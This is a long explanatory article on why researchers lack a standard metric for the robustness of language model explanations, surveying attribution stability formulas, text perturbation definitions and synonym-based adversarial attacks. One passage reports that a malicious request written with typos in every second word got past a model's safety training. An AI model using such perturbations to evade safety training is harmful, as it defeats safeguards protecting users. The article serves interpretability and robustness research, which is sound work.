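# Why there is no standard formula for the robustness of language model explanations to adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs

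## What would a robustness metric for an explanation have to measure?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text by training on very large amounts of it. People who use these models often want to know why a model gave a particular output, but this is hard to see because the model computes the output through billions of unlabeled arithmetic operations. In interpretability research, an explanation is any account of why a model produced an output. Explanation robustness is how far that account stays the same in content, or stays true of the model, when someone alters the input or when the input comes from unfamiliar data. Researchers have proposed formulas for measuring it since at least 2018 but have not agreed on one.

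### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution, a common kind of explanation, gives each word in the input a score for its importance to the model's answer. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a model that has to label the phrase "a sometimes tedious film" as positive or negative. If the model answers "negative", the attribution would probably give "tedious" a high score and "film" a low one. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, compute these scores by changing parts of the input many times and recording how the output responds. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the scores show which parts of the input matter but not necessarily how the model uses them.

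Other explanations draw on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. A probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to the activations to detect one property, such as whether the phrase contains criticism. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent the activations as a few active features that people can label; for this phrase the labels might be "boredom" and "film review". A circuit is a subset of the model's components that researchers propose carries out a given behaviour, such as moving information from "tedious" to the point where the model forms its answer. A model can also produce a written reason, for example that "tedious" expresses disapproval.

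An attribution is a list of numbers, a circuit is a graph, and a written reason is a text, so any formula that compares explanations must first specify which kind it applies to. For example, a formula could subtract one attribution's scores from another's, but subtraction makes no sense for written reasons.

### Robust answers and robust explanations

Most work on robustness concerns the model's answers. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, describe robustness as the degree to which a model's output stays stable or correct under input perturbations and distribution shift. The most severe perturbations are adversarial inputs, which someone finds by searching for a version of the input that makes the model fail. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to fit or test something and the data it is later used on. For example, if a classifier fitted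 to film reviews receives restaurant reviews, the restaurant reviews are out-of-distribution. For an explanation, what counts as out-of-distribution also depends on anything besides the model that was fitted to data.

Researchers usually report the robustness of answers as a drop in accuracy or as an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that cause a failure. Kumar and Mishra find no unified metrics even for answers, although there is a nearly standard way to measure the robustness of image classifiers to small pixel changes. Answers are still easier to score than explanations, because a test set normally supplies the correct label for each input, but no test set supplies the correct explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) explain in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that people cannot supply it either, because anyone who could judge whether an explanation matches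 the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

They call that match faithfulness and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An attribution that highlights "tedious" is plausible. But if the model labels every phrase containing "sometimes" as negative, the faithful attribution highlights "sometimes", even if that looks odd to a reader.

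A small change to an input can alter the explanation of a model's prediction while barely affecting the prediction itself. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) searched for small changes to a photograph of a dog that would alter the attribution as much as possible. The classifier labelled the original and the altered picture as the same breed with almost the same probability (0.7308 and 0.7307), yet the two attributions looked very different. An accuracy test would not have detected this difference. The search took too much computation to run on more than a few photographs of this size, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often.

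A robustness metric would naturally track whether an explanation stays faithful when the input changes, but researchers have no settled way to measure faithfulness. A common test alters the words that an attribution ranks highest and records how far the model's confidence falls, on the reasoning that a faithful ranking should produce a large fall. Ju and colleagues ran this test on three attribution methods with film-review sentences. When they deleted the top words, leave-one-out, which scores a word by deleting it, produced the largest average fall (0.541, against 0.477 and 0.466 for the other two). When they replaced the top words with likely alternatives, a method that scores words by replacement came first (0.391, against 0.378 for leave-one-out). The third method, HEDGE, came first in neither test, but it did when the researchers blanked out the unimportant words instead, which is close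 to what HEDGE itself does. Each method did best on the test that most resembled it, so the results of a robustness metric built on faithfulness would also depend on which test it used.

### A template and what it leaves open

Many of the proposals fit, with some adjustment, a single template:

$$R(E, x) = \operatorname{Agg}_{x' \in N(x)} \; d\big(E(x), E(x')\big)$$

Here x is the original input and E(x) is its explanation. The neighbourhood N(x) is the set of altered inputs x' that the test treats as close to x. The distance between two explanations is d, and Agg is a rule that reduces those distances to one number, R. A low R means a stable explanation. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) defines a measure called max-sensitivity, in which N is everything within a radius r of the input, d is the length of the difference between two lists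 of scores, and Agg is the maximum.

Every slot can be filled in other ways. Even for E, naming a method is not enough, because some methods give different scores each time they run. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran several explainers 50 times on the same unaltered inputs from tables of medical and commercial records. SHAP returned practically identical scores on two of the four datasets, while DiCE came close to a baseline of random scores on one of them. When an explainer's scores vary between runs, part of the distance between E(x) and E(x') is noise that would appear even if x' were identical to x.

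To test nearby inputs, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola search a small region around the input for the worst case, whereas *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) uses random noise. Both methods suit inputs made of continuous numbers. Words are discrete, so deciding what should count as a small change to a text is a separate problem.

The choice of distance between explanations matters just as much. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) defines a flip rate, the share of inputs for which the top-scoring word changes after the alteration. Suppose an attribution gives "tedious" 0.50 and "sometimes" 0.45, and after a small edit gives them 0.46 and 0.49. The scores have moved by about 0.06 in Euclidean distance, but the top word has flipped. Now suppose the scores go from 0.90 and 0.05 to 0.50 and 0.45. They have moved about 0.57, ten times as far, but the top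 word is the same, so the change does not count as a flip. Neither distance can be applied to written reasons. *RobustExplain* (2026), which tests explanations that language models write for product recommendations, combines four measures of text similarity, including the overlap of key terms, using weights its authors chose.

Changing the aggregation rule can reverse a ranking of explainers even when everything else is fixed. For example, two explainers, A and B, might have the following distances on three altered versions of the same input.

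| Explainer | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A is more robust by the mean, but B is more robust by the worst case. This disagreement does not come from measurement error, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Someone who expects ordinary typing errors has reason to care about the mean, and someone who expects an opponent to search for version 3, about the maximum. Both rules are in use. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, defines an average sensitivity that differs from max-sensitivity only in taking the mean. A study has to make the same choice again when it aggregates across all the original inputs in a dataset.

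A worst-case score also depends on how thoroughly the neighbourhood is searched, which the formula does not show. In practice nobody checks every member, so the largest change found is only a lower limit on the true maximum, and a shorter search can make an explainer look better. If a search of the three versions above had stopped after two, the worst case for A would have been 0.2, and A would have beaten B on both rules. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 evaluations for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower to run. LIME was still the most affected method on handwritten digits, so the shorter search cannot explain its poor result and may have made it look better than it was. If LIME had done well, it would have been unclear whether it was robust or the search was too short.

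### The constant explainer

Suppose an explainer returns 0.25 for every word of every text. Its explanations never change, so R is zero for any neighbourhood, any reasonable distance and either rule of aggregation, but they carry no information about the model. Yeh and colleagues state formally that a trivial constant explanation minimises sensitivity, and that this holds for all the related versions of the measure. Stability can therefore be at most one part of what a robustness metric measures.

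Their counterweight is infidelity, which tests whether the scores predict what the model does when the input changes substantially:

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}E(x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here I is a random change to the input and f(x) is the model's output. If the changes remove words, the first term is the sum of the removed words' scores, and the rest is the actual fall in the output. Suppose removing "tedious" lowers the model's probability for "negative" from 0.9 to 0.3, a fall of 0.6. The constant explainer predicts a fall of 0.25, so its squared error is about 0.12. An explainer that gave "tedious" a score of 0.55 would have a squared error of 0.0025.

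This exposes the constant explainer but leaves another choice open, the distribution from which the changes I are drawn. Yeh and colleagues prove that several well-known attribution methods are each optimal under some choice of this distribution. Infinitely small changes to one feature at a time lead to the gradient, removing one feature at a time leads to occlusion scores, and a particular way of drawing random subsets leads to the Shapley values on which SHAP rests. So infidelity cannot be used to determine which of these methods is the most faithful until someone decides which changes matter.

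Stability and faithfulness can improve together. Yeh and colleagues found that averaging an explanation over nearby inputs, which lowers its sensitivity, also lowered its infidelity in most cases, provided the smoothing was moderate. But when one explainer is more stable and another is more faithful, there is no agreed way to weigh the two scores against each other.

### Warranted change

The template also has no term for cases where an explanation ought to change. If an edit causes the model to reach its answer in a different way, a faithful explanation will differ from the original one, but R will penalize the difference.

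Researchers have often tried to rule out changes in the model's reasoning by considering only altered inputs that leave its answer unchanged. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this assumes a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Ju and colleagues tested this assumption with a model in two parts. One part selects about a fifth of the words in a film review, and the other labels the review from those words alone, so the selection shows what the label is based on without an attribution method. They then used TextFooler, a program that swaps words for near-synonyms, to search for versions of each sentence that kept the label but changed the selection as much as possible. With 10 percent of the words changed, 31.8 percent of the sentences had a version whose selection shared no word with the original selection, even when synonyms counted as the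 same word. With 20 percent changed, 50.5 percent did.

Those percentages should not be applied to ordinary language models, because the researchers built this model for the purpose and searched for the worst case. A fifth of a short sentence is also only a few words, so it is easier to change the selection completely. But counterexamples are enough to refute the assumption as a general rule, and the experiment produced many. Ju and colleagues add that with two possible labels, even random reasoning would repeat the same answer half the time.

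A complete metric would compare the change in the explanation with the change in the model's own computation, and penalise only the mismatch. But measuring the relevant change in the computation requires a trustworthy account of that computation, which the explanation was supposed to provide. Ju and colleagues avoided this problem only by building a model whose selections they could see. Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, offer a partial solution. They divide the change in the explanation by the change in either the model's internal representation of the input or its raw output scores, so an explanation scores badly if it changes much more than the model does. The version with internal representations requires access to the model's internals and treats any change there as relevant, even if it has no bearing on the answer. The version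 with output scores doesn't need that access, but it misses changes in the computation that leave the output the same.

How much change is warranted also depends on what the explanation is for. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider an image classifier that relies partly on background noise, more in some pictures than in others. An engineer debugging the classifier wants the explanation to include the noise, even if that makes the explanation unstable. A scientist using the classifier to study the objects in the pictures wants an explanation that leaves the noise out, and may reasonably require it to be more stable than the model. They doubt that the question has an absolute answer, and say that no single value of their own measure is ideal for every purpose.

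### What exactly is missing

Formulas do exist. Four of the works above, all from 2026, introduce their own measures: the flip rate, the stability score under random noise, the weighted text similarity, and a measure by Conti and colleagues of how far down a ranking the order of input features stays reliable across repeated runs. Metrics for attributions have also converged somewhat. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical taxonomy, describes infidelity and max-sensitivity as two families of metrics that "have become standard". Both are widely used, but each is a family because the user must set the radius, the norm and the distribution of changes, so two studies that both report max-sensitivity may have measured different things.

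There is less convergence on metrics for explanations other than attributions. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes robustness as a critical and underexplored part of evaluating sparse autoencoder features. Barez and colleagues, who cover features, circuits and probes together, see the lack of standardised evaluation as a persistent problem. They propose a framework with five dimensions: stability, faithfulness, completeness, causal validity and usefulness to people. They include a formula for consistency across paraphrases, but state that their metrics are "not uniquely correct" and that other formalisations may suit particular contexts better. The field has not agreed on one formula, with its settings, that would make results from different studies comparable.

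## What counts as a small change to a text?

For images, the neighbourhood N(x) in the template is easy to define. An image is a grid of numbers, so a researcher can let each pixel change by at most a small amount ε, and every picture within that limit will look much like the original. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give 8/255 as an example in *Position*, a paper on adversarial attacks against language models. This allows a change of up to 8 steps on a 255-step brightness scale. Passing a test within the limit is necessary for robustness but does not guarantee it. But the limit let researchers compare methods numerically.

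Text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way a pixel can, because a language model reads tokens, which are words or parts of words, and there is nothing halfway between two tokens. Similar spelling doesn't imply similar meaning either: "fun" and "gun" differ by one letter, while "film" and "movie" mean nearly the same thing but are spelled very differently. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out that two different texts are never indistinguishable, so a "small" change has to mean something other than an invisible one. The paper separates four possible requirements: the same meaning, no new grammatical errors, a large overlap in characters, and nothing that makes a reader suspect tampering. An edit can meet some of these and fail others. For example, "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" is grammatical and close to Shakespeare's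 line in spelling, but it has a different meaning.

Much research on attacks against language models no longer limits how much the attacker can change a text. Rando and colleagues explain that a harmful answer is a failure whatever the input was, so the attacker does not need to stay near any original text. Research on explanations still needs a limit, because comparing the explanations of x and x' only makes sense if the two texts are close.

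### Edit distance

The simplest substitute for the pixel limit is edit distance, the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. It is exact and needs no second model, but it doesn't measure changes in meaning.

Li and colleagues connect the two by assumption in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. They suppose that some ideal map $f_c$ assigns each text its true meaning, and that constants $L_1$ and $L_2$, both above zero, exist such that for all pairs of texts

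$$L_1 \, d_x(x_i, x_j) \;\le\; d_c\big(f_c(x_i), f_c(x_j)\big) \;\le\; L_2 \, d_x(x_i, x_j)$$

where $d_x$ is edit distance and $d_c$ is the distance in meaning. The right-hand side licenses the inference that a text a few edits away means nearly the same. The left-hand side licenses the opposite inference, that a text many edits away means something different.

The versions of "the film is tedious" below show how far apart the constants must be. Each word counts as one token, and the distances in meaning are invented values on a scale from 0 (same) to 1 (opposite).

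| Altered text | Edits | Distance in meaning | Distance per edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the movie is tedious" | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| "the film is not tedious" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "it bores you from beginning to end" | 7 | 0.05 | 0.007 |

Because of the inserted "not", $L_2$ must be at least 1, and because of the paraphrase, $L_1$ can be at most 0.007. For a single edit, the assumption then implies only that the meaning changes by between 0.007 and 1, nearly the whole scale. Paraphrasing a full page takes hundreds of edits and would bring $L_1$ much closer to zero.

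A more general problem is that the assumption holds for almost any map of meanings, however erratic, if texts have a fixed maximum length. The number of pairs of texts is then finite, so $L_1$ can be the smallest distance per edit among them and $L_2$ the largest. The assumption fails only if the map gives two different texts exactly the same meaning, because the smallest value is then zero.

Li and colleagues defend the assumption on practical grounds. They argue that nobody can search a hypothetical space of meanings, and that small edits typically shift the meaning only a little, so edit distance reflects meaning "locally" and is a "practical proxy". Restricting the claim to nearby texts does rule out the full paraphrase as a counterexample. But "movie" and "not" are each one edit away, and their effects on meaning differ by a factor of a hundred in the table. The typical effect of a small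 edit is also a weak guide, because an adversarial search looks for exceptions. Li and colleagues checked whether their one-token attacks had changed the subject by fitting probes to detect one broad property per dataset, such as whether a prompt was harmful. The probes' miss rate was at most 4.5 percentage points higher on the altered texts than on the originals. This suggests that the attacks rarely changed the broad property, but a probe for business news would still detect it in a headline with "not" inserted. For each of the three models, the miss rate rose most on the dataset about sentiment, which a single word can reverse.

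Edit distance is also weakly related to meaning in measured data. Tran (2026) had a language model judge whether 313 pairs of texts meant the same, as part of *perturber*, a tool that applies 68 kinds of alteration to a text. The rank correlation between edit distance and the judge's same-meaning rate was −0.37. Most of the alterations were meant to preserve meaning, so a more varied sample could give a different figure.

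### Synonyms

Counting only synonym swaps as small changes rules out inserting "not", but it also rules out all reordering and longer rewording. Programs that are meant to swap synonyms also often substitute words that are not synonyms.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined PWWS, an attack program that takes replacements from the lexical database WordNet. WordNet groups synonyms by sense, but PWWS ignores the grouping. In the review "I highly recommend it", "commend" would be an acceptable replacement for "recommend", but "urge" is a synonym for a different sense of the word. Of 26,600 words PWWS replaced in news texts, 20.2 percent received a synonym for the right sense and 75.4 percent a synonym for a wrong one. Other programs choose replacements whose word embeddings are closest to the original word's. Embeddings are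 lists of numbers that place related words close together. Among 30 such neighbours, Chiang and Lee found on average about one WordNet synonym, usually for the wrong sense. WordNet does not list every acceptable replacement, so these results probably undercount acceptable replacements somewhat.

When people judge altered texts, their ratings depend heavily on what they are asked. In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced the program TextFooler, judges rated altered film-review sentences as similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0) to the originals, and the average was 0.91. Morris and colleagues instead asked judges whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's film-review sentences averaged 3.37. Across three datasets, TextFooler averaged 3.28 and a second program, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70, both below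 the minimum of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues propose. They argue that people will call two sentences similar if only a few words differ, even when the meaning has changed. For example, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The attacks in the two studies targeted different classifiers, so the wording of the question may not explain the whole gap.

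*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) estimates how many attacks preserve a text's meaning, which an average rating does not show. Crowd workers rated 100 single-word swaps from each of four attack programs, with the surrounding text, on a seven-point scale. For TextFooler, the best of the four, 24 percent scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"). Most attacks swap several words, so the researchers multiplied the probabilities. With two swaps, the chance that both are acceptable is 0.24 × 0.24, or about 6 percent. After accounting for how many words each program usually changes, they concluded that between 96 and 99 percent of successful attacks did not preserve the meaning. The standard is strict, since one doubtful word disqualifies a whole text, and the calculation treats the swaps as independent. Hauser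 and colleagues still consider it generous to the attacks, because readers are less likely to accept several changes together than each one alone.

Results look better when the test is less strict. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), annotators only had to say whether a text was positive or negative, and 85 percent of 100 original examples kept their sentiment after a synonym swap. *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacks on text classifiers, describes keeping the label as a narrow aspect of keeping the meaning. It is too narrow for explanations, because changing "tedious" to "clumsy" leaves a review negative but should change a written reason that mentions boredom.

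These results also weaken one part of the experiment by Ju and colleagues, who used TextFooler to change which words a model selected. Some of the altered sentences probably meant something different from the originals, and for those the new selection may have been warranted.

### Similarity thresholds

Many attack programs also filter altered texts with a sentence encoder, a network that turns a text into a single list of numbers. The program accepts an altered text only if the cosine similarity between its list and the original's is above a threshold. This can in principle admit rewordings of any length, but in practice changing single words has little effect on the encoder's output. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words in news texts and found that similarity fell by about as much with antonyms as with synonyms. Even with random common words, similarity stayed above roughly 0.80, and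 attack programs often set their thresholds at around 0.85 or lower. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example in which adding two harmless words ("very well") to a long sentence about grants produced a similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence produced 0.98, so any threshold that accepts the harmless change to that sentence also accepts the negation.

Morris and colleagues used human ratings to choose stricter similarity thresholds, 0.90 for swapped words and 0.98 for whole sentences, and added a grammar checker. Judges then agreed, on average, that TextFooler's alterations kept the meaning (3.94 to 4.18 on three datasets). But the attack's success rate fell from between 85 and 95 percent on five datasets to between 5 and 15 percent. Hauser and colleagues object that thresholds this strict also exclude many swaps that people had accepted. In their own data, people accepted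 more swaps as similarity rose, but no cut-off separated the good swaps from the bad.

Morris and colleagues changed only the limits on which changes the search could make, so those limits alone caused the fall in success. They also found that TextFooler's reported advantage over GeneticAttack came from looser limits. Under equal limits, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler's, at 95.0 against 91.1 percent with loose limits and 12.0 against 10.6 percent with strict ones. A worst-case score for explanations depends on the same kind of search, so the ranking of two explainers could also reverse if they were tested under different limits.

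### Paraphrases and typing errors

A second language model can rewrite the whole text, which allows paraphrases that edit distance and synonym lists exclude. The neighbourhood is then whatever that model produces, with no rule for deciding whether a given text belongs to it. Tran exempts such rewrites from the tool's guarantee of reproducibility because they can differ from run to run. Rewrites also tend to be easier for language models to predict than the original text. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) found this for questions, and found that typing errors made questions harder to predict. Each rewrite must also be checked to make sure it keeps the original meaning. Tran used a language model for this check, and it accepted a rewrite beginning "Why did the capital of France" as equivalent to "What is the capital of France".

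Typing errors are easier to define. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) made them by hitting neighbouring keys, changing punctuation and capitals, and leaving out spaces. They call an edit intent-preserving if a human reader would take both versions to express the same intent, and 94.6 percent of their pairs were classed as meeting this definition by a language model. Allowing only typing errors excludes all rewording, but an error can still produce a different real word. F and G are neighbours on the keyboard, so "a fun film" can become "a gun film". Tran notes that a typing error can also split a familiar word into several rare tokens. The attribution for the altered text may then contain more scores than the original's, so a distance that subtracts one list of scores from the other needs an extra rule for matching them.

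David and colleagues distinguish intent-preserving edits, which keep the meaning of a request, from behaviour-preserving edits, which leave the model's response unchanged. In one of their examples, a malicious request with typing errors in every second word kept its intent but got past the model's safety training. A neighbourhood based on how people read a text would include the misspelled version, but the model responded to it differently, so a faithful explanation should differ too.

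### Regions in embedding space

A language model first turns each token into a vector of numbers called an embedding. Researchers can change these numbers by at most ε, as they would the pixel values of an image. Because this space is continuous, formulas such as max-sensitivity apply without modification. But almost every point within that range matches no token's embedding, so nobody could type it as input. An explanation could fail at those points but hold for every real text nearby.

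A small region around a word's embedding may contain no other word, and a large one includes unrelated words. Chiang and Lee found that about 27 of a word's 30 nearest neighbours were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the word, even in a separate embedding space that its designers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. A given ε also means different things in different models, because each has its own embeddings. Some proofs of worst-case robustness use the region spanned by the embeddings of a word's synonyms, which ties the region to real words but makes it depend on the quality of the synonym list.

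### Text distance as a divisor

A formula does not have to treat every text in the neighbourhood alike. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, divide the change in the attribution by the change in the text:

$$k(x) = \max_{x' \in N(x)} \frac{d\big(E(x), E(x')\big)}{d_s(x, x')}$$

Here $d_s$ is the distance between the two texts, and the comparison includes only texts that keep the original's predicted class. A high k means that a small edit caused a large change in the explanation, so a method scores better if its explanations change only after heavy rewriting. The distance $d_s$ also sets the boundary of N(x).

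Ivankay and colleagues don't base $d_s$ on spelling, since similar strings can have entirely different meanings. They mainly use the cosine similarity from a sentence encoder, with $d_s$ equal to (1 − similarity)/2, so the encoder's mistakes directly affect the score. With the similarities from the sentence about grants, $d_s$ is 0.02 for the harmless rewording and 0.01 for the negation. If both edits changed the attribution by 0.3, k would be 15 for the rewording and 30 for the negation, even though the negation is more likely to warrant a change in attribution. Similarly, in one of their own examples, a sports story about Pittsburgh's quarterback Ben Roethlisberger, the attack changed "ben vs. the streak" to "ben vs. the steelers", which sets him against his own team, and the similarity was still 0.97.

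They also propose two other measures. One is the relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text. This "distance" is negative if the altered text is more predictable than the original, as model-written paraphrases often are. The other is the number of added grammatical errors, which cannot serve as a divisor by itself because it is zero for any grammatical edit, even one that reverses the meaning.

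Using the same named alterations in every study would at least make results comparable, and Tran's tool precisely defines its 68 alterations for that purpose. It does not include a recommended selection, because Tran thinks a fixed list would build one experiment's choices into a tool meant for many experiments.

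## How is the stability of word-importance scores measured?

Feature attributions have more robustness formulas than other kinds of explanation because each attribution is a list of numbers, and two lists of numbers are easy to compare. The formulas differ in how they compare the lists and in what, if anything, they divide the difference by. Either choice can change which method or model looks more robust.

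### Ratios and largest changes

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola took their measure from calculus. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than some constant multiple of the change in its input. They look only at inputs near x, since very different inputs have no reason to share an explanation, and estimate the constant as

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{x' \in N(x)} \frac{\|E(x)-E(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2}$$

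The bars with the subscript 2 stand for Euclidean length. If the input moves by 0.1 and the scores move by 0.5, the ratio is 5. But multiplying every score by ten also multiplies the ratio by ten, even though the words keep the same relative importance. This matters because the two researchers use the ratio to compare attribution methods whose scores differ greatly in size.

Max-sensitivity, the measure by Yeh and colleagues, has no divisor:

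$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(E,x,r)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\|E(x')-E(x)\|$$

If the Lipschitz ratio is at most L within the radius r, max-sensitivity is at most rL. A bound on max-sensitivity does not limit the ratio, which can grow indefinitely while max-sensitivity stays finite. For example, many networks contain units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. If the attribution is the gradient of such a unit, it is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive inputs. An input 0.001 from zero has a ratio of about 1,000, because crossing zero changes the attribution by 1 over a distance of about 0.001. For an input 0.0001 from zero, the ratio is about 10,000. Max-sensitivity is 1 for both inputs if r is large enough to reach across zero.

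Both formulas subtract one input from another, so applying them to text requires embeddings. For discrete data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest a weaker version that compares x only with test examples within a fixed distance of x. They used it on a test set of about 600 criminal-justice records. This version needs no invented inputs, but few film reviews are near-copies of each other, so many would have nothing to be compared with.

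Ivankay and colleagues keep the ratio but avoid subtraction. As the previous section described, their measure k divides by a distance between texts. For the distance between attributions they use

$$d = \frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

where ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of scores. The distance is 0 if the scores rise and fall together and 1 if they do so in exactly opposite ways. Multiplying one list by ten makes no difference to it.

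When two texts are nearly identical, the divisor is close to zero, so small differences in it change k a lot. In one of the paper's examples, replacing "press" with "hit" in "press the delete key" gave a similarity of 0.98 and a k of 30. Replacing "press" with "newspaper" gave a similarity of 0.80 and a k of 1.1. The change in attribution was less than three times as large in the first case, so most of the difference in k comes from the divisor.

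The researchers also compared two search programs on the same 16 combinations of classifier and attribution method for each of five datasets. Over a range of edit sizes, their new program, which takes replacement words from a language model, found values of k about 30 to 50 percent higher than the older program's for most combinations, or 50 to 150 percent higher when the divisor was the relative increase in perplexity. Even these values may be too low, because the new program keeps the replacement that changes the attribution most rather than searching for the highest ratio.

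### Distances between two lists of scores

People who read an attribution often look only at the order of the words, or at the few words with the highest scores. Researchers therefore use several distances that ignore the exact scores:

- **Kendall's tau** looks at every pair of words. It is the number of pairs that keep their order minus the number that reverse it, divided by the total number of pairs.
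- **Spearman's correlation** is the Pearson correlation between the words' ranks.
- **Top-k overlap**, or the Jaccard index, divides the number of words in both top-k lists by the number in at least one of them.
- **F1** divides twice the number of shared words by the combined length of the two lists. For explanations that select words without scoring them, researchers can apply it to the selections before and after an edit (rationale-shift F1).
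- **The top-word flip** records only whether the highest-scoring word changed.

The mean absolute difference, by contrast, uses the scores themselves and averages how far each one moved.

Suppose someone replaces "tedious" with "dull" in "a sometimes tedious but honest film", and the attribution scores change as follows. The scores are invented.

| | a | sometimes | tedious / dull | but | honest | film |
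|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| After | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

The distances suggest very different amounts of change. The measures in the first five rows treat "dull" and "tedious" as the same item because they occupy the same position, while the two overlap measures treat them as different words.

| Measure | Result | Result if nothing had changed |
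|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute difference | 0.02 | 0 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.99 | 1 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.89 | 1 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.73 | 1 |
| Top-word flip | yes | no |
| F1 of the top three words | 0.67 | 1 |
| Overlap of the top three words | 0.50 | 1 |

The first two measures show almost no change, but the one that compares only the top-scoring word gives its worst possible result. The appropriate measure depends on what users see. If a program highlights only the top word, users will see "tedious" highlighted before the edit and "sometimes" after it. If it shades all six words by their scores, users will hardly notice a difference.

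Thresholds add to the disagreement. F1 and overlap use the same two sets of words and always rank pairs of explanations in the same order. But if a study counts an explanation as broken when similarity falls below 0.6, the same explanation can be broken according to overlap and intact according to F1.

A paper's formula doesn't always match the measure it names. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) defines an F1 score for agreement with human-marked words, but its printed formula divides the shared words by all the words in either set. That is the Jaccard index, which would be 0.50 in the example where F1 is 0.67. *Quantifying True Robustness* (Burger, 2025) describes Kendall's tau as counting reversed pairs, but prints a formula that counts the positions at which the two ranked lists contain different words. If the last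 of six words moves to the top and the others keep their order, all six positions change, but only 5 of the 15 pairs reverse, so the usual tau is 0.33.

### Credit for synonyms

The overlap in the example was low partly because "tedious" and "dull" counted as different words. Burger proposes giving partial credit for such pairs:

$$J_W(A,B)=\frac{\sum_{a \in A}\mathrm{Syn}\big(a,M(a)\big)}{|A\cup B|}$$

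A and B are the lists of top words before and after the edit. For a word a in A, M(a) is the word in B that it turned into. Syn is a similarity between 0 and 1, and equals 1 for a word that stayed the same. A word with no counterpart in B adds nothing to the score. If "tedious" and "dull" have a similarity of 0.9, the weighted overlap is 2.9/4, or 0.73. This version cannot exceed 0.75 here, even for a perfect synonym, because the denominator counts the two words separately. Burger also gives a version that counts them once, which yields 2.9/3, or 0.97.

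To test how much the weighting matters, Burger ran adversarial searches on tweets, which averaged 11 words, and on patients' descriptions of symptoms, which averaged 29. A search succeeded if it pushed the similarity of the two explanations below a threshold, set in turn at 30, 40, 50 and 60 percent. Burger then recalculated the similarities with credit for synonyms, using word embeddings for Syn. The table shows the share of successful searches, averaged over the four thresholds. Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each word moved. Rank-biased overlap combines the overlap of the top word, the top two words and so on, and the version shown weights the whole list relatively evenly.

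| Measure | Tweets, unweighted | Tweets, weighted | Symptoms, unweighted | Symptoms, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Spearman's footrule | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Rank-biased overlap | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Positions that differ ("Kendall") | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Burger concludes that earlier findings of instability are suspect if they rest on the Jaccard index or the footrule. The unweighted columns alone justify caution because the share of successful searches ranges from 9 percent to nearly all, depending on the measure. Position counting does badly because moving one word up the list shifts others out of place.

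However, the weighted figures probably make the explanations look too robust. Burger applied the weights only to the final results, because repeating the searches with them would have taken more than a month of computing. Burger considers this design conservative because weighting can only raise the similarity. That is true of the altered texts the original searches found, but searches that used the weighted measure might have found more damaging ones.

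The source of the synonym scores also matters, although Burger judges the choice not "particularly important". Embeddings give some credit to related words that are not synonyms. When Burger used WordNet instead, the weighted success rate for Jaccard overlap rose from 0.01 to 0.34 on the tweets and from 0.08 to 0.28 on the symptoms.

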